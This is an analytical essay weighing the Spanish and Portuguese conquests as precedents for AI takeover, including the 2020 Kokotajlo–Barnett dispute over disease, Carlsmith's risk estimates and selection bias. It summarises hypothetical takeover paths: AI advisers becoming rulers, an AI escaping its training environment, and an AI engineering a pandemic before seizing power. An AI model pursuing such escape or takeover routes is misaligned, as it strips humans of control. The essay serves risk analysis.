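# Selection bias, epidemics and small-force conquests as precedents for AI takeover

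## Small-force conquests as precedents for AI takeover

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. None has happened, so people who want to judge how likely one is sometimes look to small-force conquests, in which attackers with some advantage subdue a much larger society, starting with a force far smaller than the defenders could field. The usual examples are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century. Critics reply that Old World diseases killed Aztecs and Incas in great numbers while largely sparing the Spaniards, and that people who look for the most dramatic conquests will tend to pick ones where the attackers were helped in this way.

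Much of the AI debate about these conquests goes back to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Kokotajlo, who then worked at the research group AI Impacts, later explained that he was answering a view he had heard from several people, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarized it, the view is that one entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. A large state might start out near that position, but an AI system would have to outgrow everybody else. That would probably require an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the work of improving AI) that happened in one place. People who hold the view expect any such explosion to spread over many companies and countries, so they conclude that no single system is likely to get far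 enough ahead.

Kokotajlo calls a common version of this "The China Argument". According to this argument, China is far more capable than any single human being and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than China to do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) made a related point in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He described China as a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the second-largest military in the world. He argued that competition keeps China in check, and he expected it to do the same for misaligned AI systems. His claim is milder than the one Kokotajlo attacks, because he does not say that an AI would have to outweigh everyone at once to take over. But he thought humanity would be doomed if somebody suddenly built a very advanced system in a world otherwise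 like that of 2021.

### Three conquests and four lessons

Kokotajlo answered with counterexamples, but cautioned that he was no historian and that one set of case studies proves nothing about AI. He had read only encyclopedia articles on the subject when he wrote.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. A revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés rebuilt his army in the city of Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the country. Kokotajlo writes that the disease killed many "on all sides", which leaves out the Spaniards' resistance to it. For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to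 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztec one and was suffering a civil war and a devastating plague. Pizarro won an audience with the emperor by promising peace, ambushed him, and ruled for some months through his captive before killing him. With the help of some Inca generals he then took the capital, Cuzco, and governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

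Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, helped his king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports through which most of the world's trade ran. By Kokotajlo's account, he had carried it out by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon. Plague and civil war played no part in his success. He wanted only to take and hold ports, a much smaller aim than that of Cortés or Pizarro. Kokotajlo notes this difference, but elsewhere in the post he describes the three conquerors as "conquering three separate empires", which overstates what Afonso did.

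The size of the mismatch in Mexico depends on who counts as an attacker. The force ratio is the defenders' nominal strength divided by the attackers' strength at the start. Kokotajlo says that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. But his range for the Aztec army of 1521 gives a ratio of between 160 and 600 to one against 500 Spaniards without allies. By the last assault, the two armies were roughly the same size if the local allies are counted.

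Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of these results but not all of them. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. His self-described non-expert guess is that the other factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the invaders had gained through practice. The Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with people like the invaders.

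He draws four lessons from the three cases. A small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly despite having only a minuscule share of the world's resources, despite having technology and cunning that are better "but not that much better" than its victims', despite knowing very little about the place at first, and despite being disunited. He concludes that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think.

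Kokotajlo applies each lesson to AI. The conquistadors won largely through diplomacy, with little help from home, so he suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the advised side wins and the advisers become the real rulers. Since the Spaniards had no godlike weapons, an AI might not need them either. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwarfare, military intelligence and propaganda could be enough. Cortés knew Mexico only by rumour when he sailed, and Kokotajlo compares him with an AI that escapes its training environment knowing a few general facts about its makers and learns the rest as it goes. The Spaniards also fought one another, and in the middle of his campaign Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him. This suggests to Kokotajlo that AI systems could compete fiercely with one another and still take the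 world from humans.

Kokotajlo's conclusion depends mostly on the claim about modest advantages. In its defense, he writes that if he is wrong about the cunning and the conquistadors had no such edge, his conclusion is "even stronger", because they won with less. That follows only if technology and cunning are the only possible explanations for their success. If the invaders had another advantage that he left out or underrated, then ruling out cunning makes that advantage more important. Epidemic disease is the obvious candidate in Mexico and Peru, as Matthew Barnett and other readers soon pointed out. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that the lessons hold "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

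He also anticipated the charge of cherry-picking and rejected it. He argues that three spectacular conquerors from one small corner of Europe within a few decades cannot be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors' successes did not come amid a long string of failures. He adds that he had never heard of Afonso until the morning he started writing. He had predicted from the other two cases that a third must exist at about the same time, then looked for one and found it. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that he searched all of history for freak events, but it leaves open what the Iberians had in common. In the two American cases, part of the answer is the diseases that travelled with them.

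### Carlsmith's 40 per cent

The conquests enter numerical estimates of AI risk at one point. In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them. He broke the danger into six steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to do the same, and Carlsmith collected their answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His figures and those of the two reviewers already introduced are as follows.

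| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 25% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do very great damage | 65% | 90% | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 95% | 20% |
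| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 50% |
| Product of the six | about 5% | about 44% | about 0.5% |
| Overall figure each of them gave | 5% | 65% | 0.5% |

Small-force conquests are relevant to the step in Carlsmith's chain of probabilities where humanity loses power to AI systems. He put the chance of this at 40 per cent, given that the systems had already sought power in unintended ways and done damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Kokotajlo later called this "a mere 40%" and took it as a sign that people were using a flawed model of how conquest works, with the conquistadors as his favourite counterexample. He did not calculate how far the conquests should move the figure, but his own estimate for the step was 95 per cent. Using that estimate in Carlsmith's chain, with the other steps unchanged, raises the overall probability from about 5 per cent to about 12.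 Using Carlsmith's 40 per cent in Kokotajlo's chain lowers it from about 44 per cent to about 18.

Kokotajlo's figures in the last two rows of the table differ because, as he says in the discussion under the reviews, his real view is more pessimistic than his multiplied figures. He thinks splitting an argument into many steps pushes people towards low totals, a concern unrelated to conquest. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised at how small his own multiplied figure was, at 0.4 per cent.

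Kokotajlo's paraphrase of the 40 per cent is also a little narrower than what Carlsmith meant. Kokotajlo writes of an AI "taking over the world", while Carlsmith was estimating the chance that practically all humans permanently lose power, whether to one system or to many competing ones. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith compared this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to them even though no single human has taken over the world and human institutions hold one another in check. A balance of power among AI systems would likewise not help people who were no longer part of it. He also granted there that a story about a single dominant AI has to explain why no human institution has ever taken over the world. He thought the explanation could lie in the higher level of technology, the faster pace of change, and a long-run tendency for power to centralize, but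 he did not mention the conquistadors.

He kept his figure down because of the opposition such systems would face. He points out that the world would have better tools for detecting and restraining AI than existed in 2021, including other AI systems, and that outperforming the best individuals is different from outperforming the best organizations with the best equipment. These reasons apply to defenders who have some warning and are getting stronger, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had little warning and were getting weaker once the epidemics came.

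The 40 per cent estimate is now dated. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen from about 5 per cent to more than 10, but he gave no new figures there for the separate steps. Aschenbrenner also dated his views to about July 2021. The estimates are still useful because they show that writers who accept the conquests as evidence give an AI's bid for power, once begun, a higher chance of success.

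### Later uses of the analogy

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay James Miller wrote with extensive help from an AI system, still uses the analogy. It pairs each of thirteen ways that artificial superintelligence could turn out badly with historical cases. The section on takeover covers Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, and adds the Normans in England and southern Italy, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company's rise to rule over large parts of India.

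Miller attributes Cortés's victory to timing, alliances with discontented subject peoples, and terror, and credits "modest advantages in information, coordination, and willingness to use violence" with the result. He doesn't mention smallpox there. In his account of Peru, Pizarro exploits a civil war and "populations already weakened by disease", but the lesson Miller draws is only about capturing a few critical levers of power. He also calls Cortés's side a tiny coalition, which describes the 500 Spaniards but not the army that took Tenochtitlan. Other writers list resistance to disease among the Spanish advantages, alongside gunpowder and steel, but don't ask how much of the outcome it explains.

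Miller's stated rule is to choose precedents in which a given pattern has already caused serious harm, so his list excludes failed expeditions. Even Napoleon is included for the size of the coalition needed to remove him. The rule suits Miller's purpose of persuading people who think these dangers are fantasy that similar things have happened, but it means the list can't show how often small groups succeed.

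Kokotajlo wants to show that an AI with a modest lead could win, so he needs the conquistadors' advantages to have been modest as well. Miller, by contrast, is writing about superintelligence. He argues that if a small edge was enough for Cortés, a system with "a far larger gap in modeling power and strategic foresight" would have an easier time. If the Spaniards' edge was larger than it looks, because smallpox was part of it, Miller can still say that a superintelligence would have a larger one. Kokotajlo can't make that reply as easily, because his conclusion depends on how small an advantage has ever been enough.

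### The selection argument

The objection that disease mattered is sometimes only a point about Mexican or Peruvian history. It becomes an objection to a forecasting method when someone combines it with a point about how the reference class was chosen. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws a rate or a lesson. Attackers have a disease advantage when epidemics hit the defenders much harder than they hit the attackers.

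1. The most dramatic small-force conquests are disproportionately epidemic-aided, meaning that an epidemic struck the defenders before or during the campaign and largely spared the original attackers.
2. In those conquests the epidemics did much of the work that admirers of the comparison credit to technology and cunning.
3. Forecasters who use those conquests as their reference class therefore overrate what a small force with a modest advantage can do, and their estimates of AI takeover come out too high.

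The claim about dramatic cases has a plausible mechanism. A conquest is dramatic mostly because very few people defeated very many, and an epidemic that weakens the defenders lets a smaller force win than otherwise could. Conquests aided by epidemics will therefore be concentrated among the most lopsided ones. Kokotajlo's three cases fit this pattern, since disease was present in the two American conquests, where the attackers were fewest and took the most, and absent from Afonso's more limited campaign. But three cases are very few, and on Miller's longer list only Peru comes with any mention of disease, so the claim needs a proper count of conquests before anyone relies on it.

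The two sides disagree most about whether the epidemics were a major cause of the conquests. The presence of an epidemic does not settle this, because smallpox could have arrived too late to matter, killed the Spaniards' allies as fast as their enemies, or finished off a state that was already losing. Comparing the timing of the outbreaks with the timing of the victories could settle it.

The conclusion also depends on a premise its defenders seldom state, that an AI would have nothing comparable to a disease advantage. If it did, the epidemic-aided conquests would be rather good precedents. The premise is open to doubt because a pathogen that kills people but does not harm computers would be an extreme disease advantage. Carlsmith, in a reply to Aschenbrenner, lists bioweapons among the things a misaligned system might build without a large share of the world's computing power. But an AI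 that needs an engineered plague to win does not illustrate Kokotajlo's claim that modest advantages are enough.

Accepting all three steps removes one reason to move from Carlsmith's 40 per cent towards Kokotajlo's 95 per cent. It is not a reason to go below 40 per cent, because Carlsmith did not base his figure on the conquests.

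## The 2020 dispute over how much disease explains

Kokotajlo (2020) mentioned smallpox only once in his post on the conquistadors. Matthew Barnett, who wrote summaries for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, replied that this left out the main cause of the Spanish victories. He cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* and Charles Mann's *1493* as evidence that most historians blame Old World diseases for the fall of the American empires and think technology and strategy played a small part.

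Barnett followed Diamond on Peru, where smallpox arrived overland some years before Pizarro. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and most of his court around 1526, and then his chosen heir. Two surviving sons fought over the throne, and Pizarro arrived just after one had won. On this account the epidemic caused the civil war, so the two were not separate strokes of luck.

Barnett accepted that small groups with few military or strategic advantages have taken over large areas, but denied that small advantages are often enough by themselves. He imagined a technologically primitive tribe that was immune to a disease killing everybody else. It could wait for its enemies to die and then settle their land, and its success would be no evidence of how far good weapons or clever diplomacy can take a small force. Kokotajlo did not believe such a tribe could take over the world.

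Barnett thought the lesson for AI was that pandemics can kill enormous numbers of people. He wanted people to study AI-made pandemics as a separate risk that can be argued for without precedents of clever or well-armed conquerors.

### The 90 per cent argument

Kokotajlo's shorter answer was that Afonso won his ports without any help from disease. He kept returning to a second argument, which he called the crux for him. Even if Cortés and Pizarro could not have won without the epidemics, he argued, disease helped them only indirectly, by spreading disorder and reducing the empires' political and economic strength, and it could not have removed more than about 90 per cent of that strength. The original lesson, that a force with a small edge in technology and experience can take over a region 10,000 times its size, would then become that it can take over one 1,000 times its size in times of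 chaos. He found this second lesson almost as interesting, since he thought such times were "pretty easy to come by". Civil wars and wars between great powers often break out without an epidemic.

He gave an analogy. Suppose a virus killed 90 per cent of the world's asthmatic smokers over the age of 90, and the mathematics department at MIT then published more theorems than all the surviving smokers combined. The virus would not be the main reason for the department's lead, because the department would have published more theorems anyway.

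The starting figure of 10,000 to 1 seems to compare a whole population of several million with a few hundred soldiers. The force ratio in Mexico, between 160 and 600 to 1, counts only warriors, and the Aztec army had already been through the epidemic, so there is no reason to divide the ratio by ten again. Even the low end favours his side of the argument, but the ratio leaves out Cortés's local allies.

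### How lost people become lost power

Barnett objected to treating the epidemic as only a reduction in population. He argued that a country that loses 90 per cent of its people has more or less stopped being a civilization, and that the survivors no longer have a working chain of command. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90 per cent of Spaniards had died. Kokotajlo disagreed, because he thought the Incas would have lacked the technology and experience.

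A third commenter restated the disagreement in numbers, and both men accepted the summary. Kokotajlo thought a society that loses 90 per cent of its population loses about 90 per cent of its power. Barnett thought it loses something like 99.9 per cent or more, mainly because the survivors cannot coordinate.

Those extra nines matter a lot, because a loss of 99.9 per cent turns 10,000 to 1 into 10 to 1. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk with a written discussion, Kokotajlo remarked that if he had seen only an inventory of the Spaniards' assets, he would have guessed they could beat a force about ten times their size. By that estimate, their assets alone could explain a victory at 10 to 1, without any appeal to cunning or experience.

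The result also depends on how many people died before the fighting ended. Barnett quoted estimates that the Incas lost 60 to 90 per cent of their people within a few years, but he gave about 40 per cent for the Aztecs. Kokotajlo, speaking from memory, thought the loss at the time of the conquests was nearer 50 per cent and that later epidemics caused the remaining losses. The table below starts from his ratio of 10,000 to 1. Its last column assumes that power is proportional to the cube of the surviving population, which is one rule under which a 90 per cent loss of people means a 99.9 per cent loss of power. Neither man proposed a formula, so the rule is only an illustration.

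| Share of people killed | Ratio if power falls in step with population | Ratio if power falls as the cube of population |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6,000 to 1 | 2,160 to 1 |
| 50% | 5,000 to 1 | 1,250 to 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Barnett therefore needs both a steep conversion and a very high death toll, because with 40 or 50 per cent dead, even the steep conversion leaves the empires more than a thousand times larger than the expeditions. He could answer that a smooth curve is the wrong model, because in Peru the disease killed an emperor, his heir and most of the court, and losing a few hundred such people can break a state that could survive the deaths of many thousands of farmers.

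He gave several reasons to expect a steep conversion. An invasion tends to unite people, while a disease is an internal threat that gives them nobody to unite against. The Aztecs and Incas had no germ theory, so he expected them to have seen the epidemic as a punishment from the gods and to have blamed one another. He contrasted this with the nineteenth-century Paraguayan War, which by his figure killed up to 90 per cent of Paraguay's men but left the survivors knowing who was responsible. Deaths also understate the damage, because many survivors were ill, blind, nursing relatives or short of food after crops went untended.

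Kokotajlo accepted these points as evidence against his view, but replied that people in Mexico had dealt with Cortés in much the same way before smallpox arrived as afterwards. He thought that in Peru the worst had passed and people were already rebuilding, although by Barnett's account the civil war that followed the epidemic had barely ended.

In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a commenter raised a more basic objection to multiplying or dividing by population at all. If each conquest helps a conqueror win the next one, the commenter argued, then once the advantage passes some threshold, the size of the final empire depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. The commenter compared this to the richest people in the world, who are not a million times cleverer or luckier than average but are far enough ahead to stay on top of something that grows very large. Kokotajlo agreed,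 and called his own idea of comparing strength on paper with strength in practice "a non-starter".

That concession also weakens Kokotajlo's 90 per cent argument, since dividing 10,000 by ten assumes that the ratio was a good measure of the difficulty. It also fits the model he had just put forward in the talk, in which military takeover is a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you. The conqueror defeats rivals one at a time, recruits from the defeated, and offers a better Schelling point (an option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too) than the other claimants to power. By Kokotajlo's count, local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army.

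In a model like this, disease matters to the extent that it changes whom people join and obey. Kokotajlo had already moved towards this view in his exchange with Barnett, where he wrote that the question was whether the Spaniards could have found allies and obedient subjects as easily without the epidemics. He said he would concede if the histories showed that disease had made people desperate enough to accept offers they would otherwise have refused, or that the Spaniards would have lost against larger numbers. He expected to read instead that Aztec oppression and the newcomers' visible power had won them their allies. He also expected that without the epidemic about half of the additional warriors would have fought for the Spaniards.

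### "In times of chaos & disruption"

During the argument, Kokotajlo added his caveat about chaos and disruption to the post. He made a similar concession in a separate discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggesting that disease had helped the conquistadors mainly by causing chaos they could exploit.

Barnett thought the caveat left very little of the thesis. In his view, explaining the fall of the Incas and Aztecs by "times of chaos" was tautological, because disease had destroyed them. When Barnett put the objection this way, Kokotajlo admitted he was "somewhat close to being convinced."

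The objection is right if "chaos" means only whatever makes a society easy to conquer, because then the thesis is just that easily conquered societies can be conquered. The thesis has more content if people can recognize chaos without knowing who won, for example by checking whether a country is in a civil war. Kokotajlo needs a meaning of this second kind when he argues that chaos is common. Civil wars are common, but few follow an epidemic and the sudden death of most of a royal court. Barnett pressed this point, calling the Inca civil war extreme and unusual. If the Spaniards needed disorder that severe, the frequency of ordinary civil wars does not show that such opportunities are common.

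Barnett also doubted that anyone should expect advanced AI to appear in a world already in complete disarray. Something would first have to cause the disarray, and he thought people should study that cause instead. Kokotajlo replied that an AI might arrange a pandemic just before it tried to take over. That would be a serious danger, but the AI would not be winning with a modest advantage.

### The Black Death and other tests

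Kokotajlo proposed checking his view against the Black Death. He thought the plague had killed a share of Europe's people comparable to the share who died in the Americas at the time of the conquests. If small groups of outsiders had often seized large regions of Europe in the turmoil, he would count that as good evidence that disease had been very important in the Americas. He predicted that this had mostly not happened, though he had not read up on it, and nobody in the exchange checked.

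If European kingdoms lost something like half their people to the Black Death and kept their rulers, armies and tax collectors, then a loss on that scale need not destroy a society's ability to coordinate, and the steep conversion looks less likely. But the comparison is little help in judging disease advantage, because the Black Death also killed the people who might have invaded. If no small bands took over plague-stricken kingdoms, that would not show that a band with resistance to the plague would have failed. It would also fit the view that the Spaniards needed both an epidemic and superior weapons.

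Barnett suggested that the Plague of Athens had arguably made the city lose the Peloponnesian War, and another participant thought the Plague of Justinian might have stopped the Roman Empire from reuniting. Kokotajlo answered that no wandering band of 1,000 men had taken over the Roman Empire during the plague. He thought plagues mattered, but not so much that technology and experience stopped mattering.

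The third commenter proposed a wider survey of societies that had lost 90 per cent of their people, to see how much power they kept. Kokotajlo was tentatively in favour, but he thought such cases were probably very rare and that it was unclear how to measure power in them. He also expected most of these societies to be conquered soon afterwards, since few societies are ten times stronger than all their neighbours. A survey would therefore have to distinguish conquest by small expeditions from conquest by ordinary neighbours.

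### Predictions before the reading

The remaining test was to read the histories. Kokotajlo chose William Prescott's *The Conquest of Mexico and The Conquest of Peru*, a 1,400-page nineteenth-century narrative, and posted predictions as he started reading, to guard against finding reasons afterwards for what he already believed. He later added his verdicts, and the main ones on disease and cunning are below.

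| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed at least a tenth as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies | 80% | Yes |
| He would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| He would find evidence in the text that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
| With a naturally smaller population and the same civil war, Pizarro would have had as good a chance | 70% | Yes |
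| Cortés knew much more than the Aztec leaders about earlier contacts with Europeans | 90% | Probably true, but less so than he had thought |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs had some disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |

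He based his verdict on Cortés on the fact that the Spaniards had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. The rebellion that ended their rule might never have happened if they hadn't provoked it by massacring nobles at a festival while Cortés was away. Even if it had, they might have crushed it without help from disease, which also killed many of their Tlaxcalan allies and some Tlaxcalan leaders. He put Cortés's chance of success without disease at "definitely >10% and possibly >50%".

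The exercise was more careful than most arguments from history on internet forums. Kokotajlo committed himself in public and reported results that did not suit him, including on diplomatic cunning, which he had offered as the missing explanation. He had also wrongly ranked steel armour first among Spanish technologies. After reading, he put horses ahead of it and wondered whether the small fleet that Cortés built for the siege of the capital had been necessary for victory.

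It was a weak test of Barnett's claim, though. Several predictions were about what Kokotajlo himself would conclude, and he was the only judge. One reader praised him for giving numbers in advance but called the vague resolution criteria a major flaw. The threshold for allies and enemies was so loose that the prediction would have come true even if disease had killed nine times as many enemies as allies. Prescott gives no figures, so Kokotajlo based his "yes" on Prescott's descriptions of an epidemic that ravaged Tlaxcala along with everywhere else.

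The 10 per cent threshold has a similar problem. Suppose Cortés's chance of winning was 20 per cent without smallpox and 80 per cent with it. The prediction would be correct, but disease would still have made victory four times as likely. Kokotajlo allowed that the chance without disease might be below half, so his verdict is compatible with Barnett's view that disease was the main cause. It supports the more limited claim that a small expedition had a real chance without an epidemic.

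Only one prediction about Mexico would have favoured Barnett if it had succeeded, namely that disease helped the Spaniards keep control. Kokotajlo admitted that he might have forgotten this prediction by the time he reached the relevant part of the book and could have missed the evidence. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, he had himself raised the possibility that disease allowed the Spaniards to betray their allies and dominate the region after the capital fell. This possibility is relevant to AI takeover because a takeover has to last.

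Kokotajlo's reliance on Prescott as his main source was a further weakness. A reader who recommended newer histories objected that Prescott had worked without many of the documents available today, and that historians of his time gave little thought to what they chose to emphasize. Kokotajlo replied that the recommended books were arguably more tendentious than Prescott's. The reader also challenged the word "conquest", arguing that Cortés and Pizarro had brought down unpopular empires with the help of local allies and gained much looser control than the word suggests.

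Kokotajlo responded by defining conquest in terms of the "window of opportunity" for resistance. He argued that people have been conquered once they have no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences come decades later. This definition is sensible for thinking about AI, but it counts against his verdict on Cortés. The Aztecs expelled the Spaniards in 1520, so by this standard Cortés had not yet conquered them during the months he ruled through a captive emperor.

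### Withdrawing the caveat

Kokotajlo's note withdrawing the caveat refers to three history books without naming them and ends, "My original claims were correct." In a later review of the post, he wrote that the main criticism, about disease, seemed to have been "pretty wrong".

When a reader asked which books he meant, Kokotajlo named Mann's *1493*, Prescott's work and a book about Afonso whose title he was unsure of. He said he had also read *1491* and *1492*. The book on Afonso could not settle a question about smallpox in America, and *1493*, which Barnett had cited in support of his own view, gives the disease a larger role than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo acknowledged this on the Effective Altruism Forum and explained why he disagreed with the book.

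As Kokotajlo read it, *1493* treats the Spaniards' first attack on Tenochtitlan as a failure against a strong city and the second as a success against a city weakened by smallpox. He objected that the first "assault" was only a few hundred men killing the emperor and escaping, whereas the second followed a long siege and involved 200,000 native warriors. He added that smallpox had struck those allies too, and that the defenders still fought hard at the end. These objections are reasonable, but they are his own judgement against one of the three books he used. He said that disease had "fairly little" to do with the victory, and explained that he meant too little to undermine his conclusions.

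Kokotajlo's withdrawal of the caveat also goes further than his results for Peru allow. The prediction he marked as correct was that Pizarro would have had the same chance against a naturally smaller population that had still gone through a bloody civil war. That plays down the direct effect of the deaths but keeps the civil war as a condition of success, and a civil war is the kind of disruption the caveat was about. If Kokotajlo trusted Prescott, he had reason to drop a caveat about disease in Mexico, but the caveat he dropped was about chaos in general.

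Even if disease mattered less, the conquests would not show that a modest advantage is enough for conquest. One reader quoted a military historian who thinks almost any complex farming society of the Old World would have had overwhelming military advantages in the Americas, because of horses, steel, ships and disciplined formations as well as germs. On that view, the Spaniards might well have won without smallpox, but their military technology was thousands of years ahead of their opponents'. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor and asked whether 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have done as well. The answer affects how much of the Spanish success cunning explains, but it does not make the equipment a small advantage.

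## What choosing the most dramatic successes does to an estimate

Kokotajlo called Cortés and Pizarro probably the most extreme examples of conquest by a small force, and he added Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. All three won, because a search for conquerors finds only people who succeeded. Choosing cases because they succeeded is called selection on the outcome, and it leaves out failures and their causes.

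Political scientists often choose cases by their outcomes, because they study rare events such as revolutions and economic miracles. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explained why this can mislead them. Suppose two countries have grown faster than five others, and a researcher studies only those two and finds a feature they share. If the five slower countries also have the feature, it cannot explain the difference in growth, but the researcher won't know that without studying them too.

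Geddes tried this on a claim about economic growth. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew quickly while their governments kept trade unions weak, and several concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. She scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth in national income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the differences in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since other causes might have hidden a real effect.

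The East Asian result bears on Kokotajlo's reply to the charge of cherry-picking. Scholars of East Asia picked the region because they knew it, not for its growth rates. But its economies grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average, against 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing fast growth. Kokotajlo argued that three spectacular conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades cannot be a coincidence, and he is probably right. If expeditions from that place and time were unusually successful for some reason, though, then choosing cases by place and time also selects them by outcome.

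### Why extreme cases have extra causes

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, use a hypothetical study of regional governments to show how selection distorts a measured relationship. Each government has a score for how civic-minded its citizens are and another for how well it performs. Across all the governments, the best-fitting line shows performance rising by 0.77 points for each extra point of civic-mindedness. If the researcher keeps only governments that score 120 or more for performance, the slope drops to 0.18.

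The slope drops because governments get into the smaller group partly through factors other than their civic score. A government with a civic score of 100 would score 92.5 for performance on average, so it gets in only if other factors raise its score at least 27.5 points above that. Such factors helped most of the governments above the cut, and they are missing from the data. For conquests, the civic score corresponds to the attackers' weapons and tactics, and the performance score to the force ratio they overcame. An epidemic is one of the other factors that could have helped them.

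A researcher who looks only at successes will overestimate what somebody with a given score achieves, because everyone in the group did better than 120. The flatter slope means that the researcher will also underestimate how much each extra point of the known cause adds. That underestimate might seem to help Kokotajlo, but the selection argument is about the overestimate, because it concerns what a force with modest advantages can do.

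Collier and Mahoney also warn that people who write case studies are especially prone to what they call "complexification based on extreme cases". Close study of extreme cases is a good way to find new explanations, but the writer may then apply them to ordinary cases where they matter much less. Kokotajlo's idea that the conquistadors won through practised diplomatic cunning is an explanation of this sort. It may be true of Cortés, but nobody can tell how much cunning helps in general without looking at cunning commanders who lost.

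Luck makes the problem worse when early success leads to more success. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a model from Denrell and Liu (2012), *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, in which a result depends both on ability and on how strongly the circumstances reinforce early luck. People in the model differ less in ability than in those circumstances, so the very best results go mostly to people whose early luck was reinforced most. The people with the highest expected ability rank a little lower. Liu and Tsay also cite a study of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 did better with their next single.

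This reversal depends on how luck is distributed. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with an even chance of being skilled, and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. Each firm kept the luck it started with. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms rose steadily. When it followed a long-tailed curve, on which enormous strokes of luck are uncommon but still occur, the share rose at first and then fell back to about half. Cortés's success is therefore a poor measure of his skill as a commander, but it would be wrong to assume that he was worse than the leaders of less spectacular expeditions.

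### A model with illustrative numbers

A short calculation can show how epidemics might account for most of the lopsided wins while affecting only a few of the attempts. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Let A be the attackers' own advantage from weapons, tactics and local allies, and let D be the help they get from an epidemic. Both are measured in powers of ten, so a combined advantage of 2 is just enough to beat defenders with 100 times the attackers' strength. The attackers win if A + D is at least the base-10 logarithm of the force ratio, which leaves out local allies because A already includes their help.

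A varies between expeditions, following a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One expedition in five meets an epidemic that hits the defenders and largely spares the attackers. D is 1 for those expeditions and 0 for the rest. An epidemic is therefore worth a factor of ten, the most that Kokotajlo allowed for disease in his 90 per cent argument.

Take 1,000 expeditions, each at a force ratio of 1,000 to 1. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3.

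1. 200 of them meet an epidemic. They need A to be at least 2, which is the average, so half of them win. That makes 100 wins.
2. The other 800 need A to be at least 3, which is two standard deviations above the average. A normal variable gets that high 2.3 per cent of the time, which makes about 18 wins.
3. Altogether there are 118 wins, so the success rate is 11.8 per cent.
4. Of the 118 winners, 100 had an epidemic on their side, which is 85 per cent.

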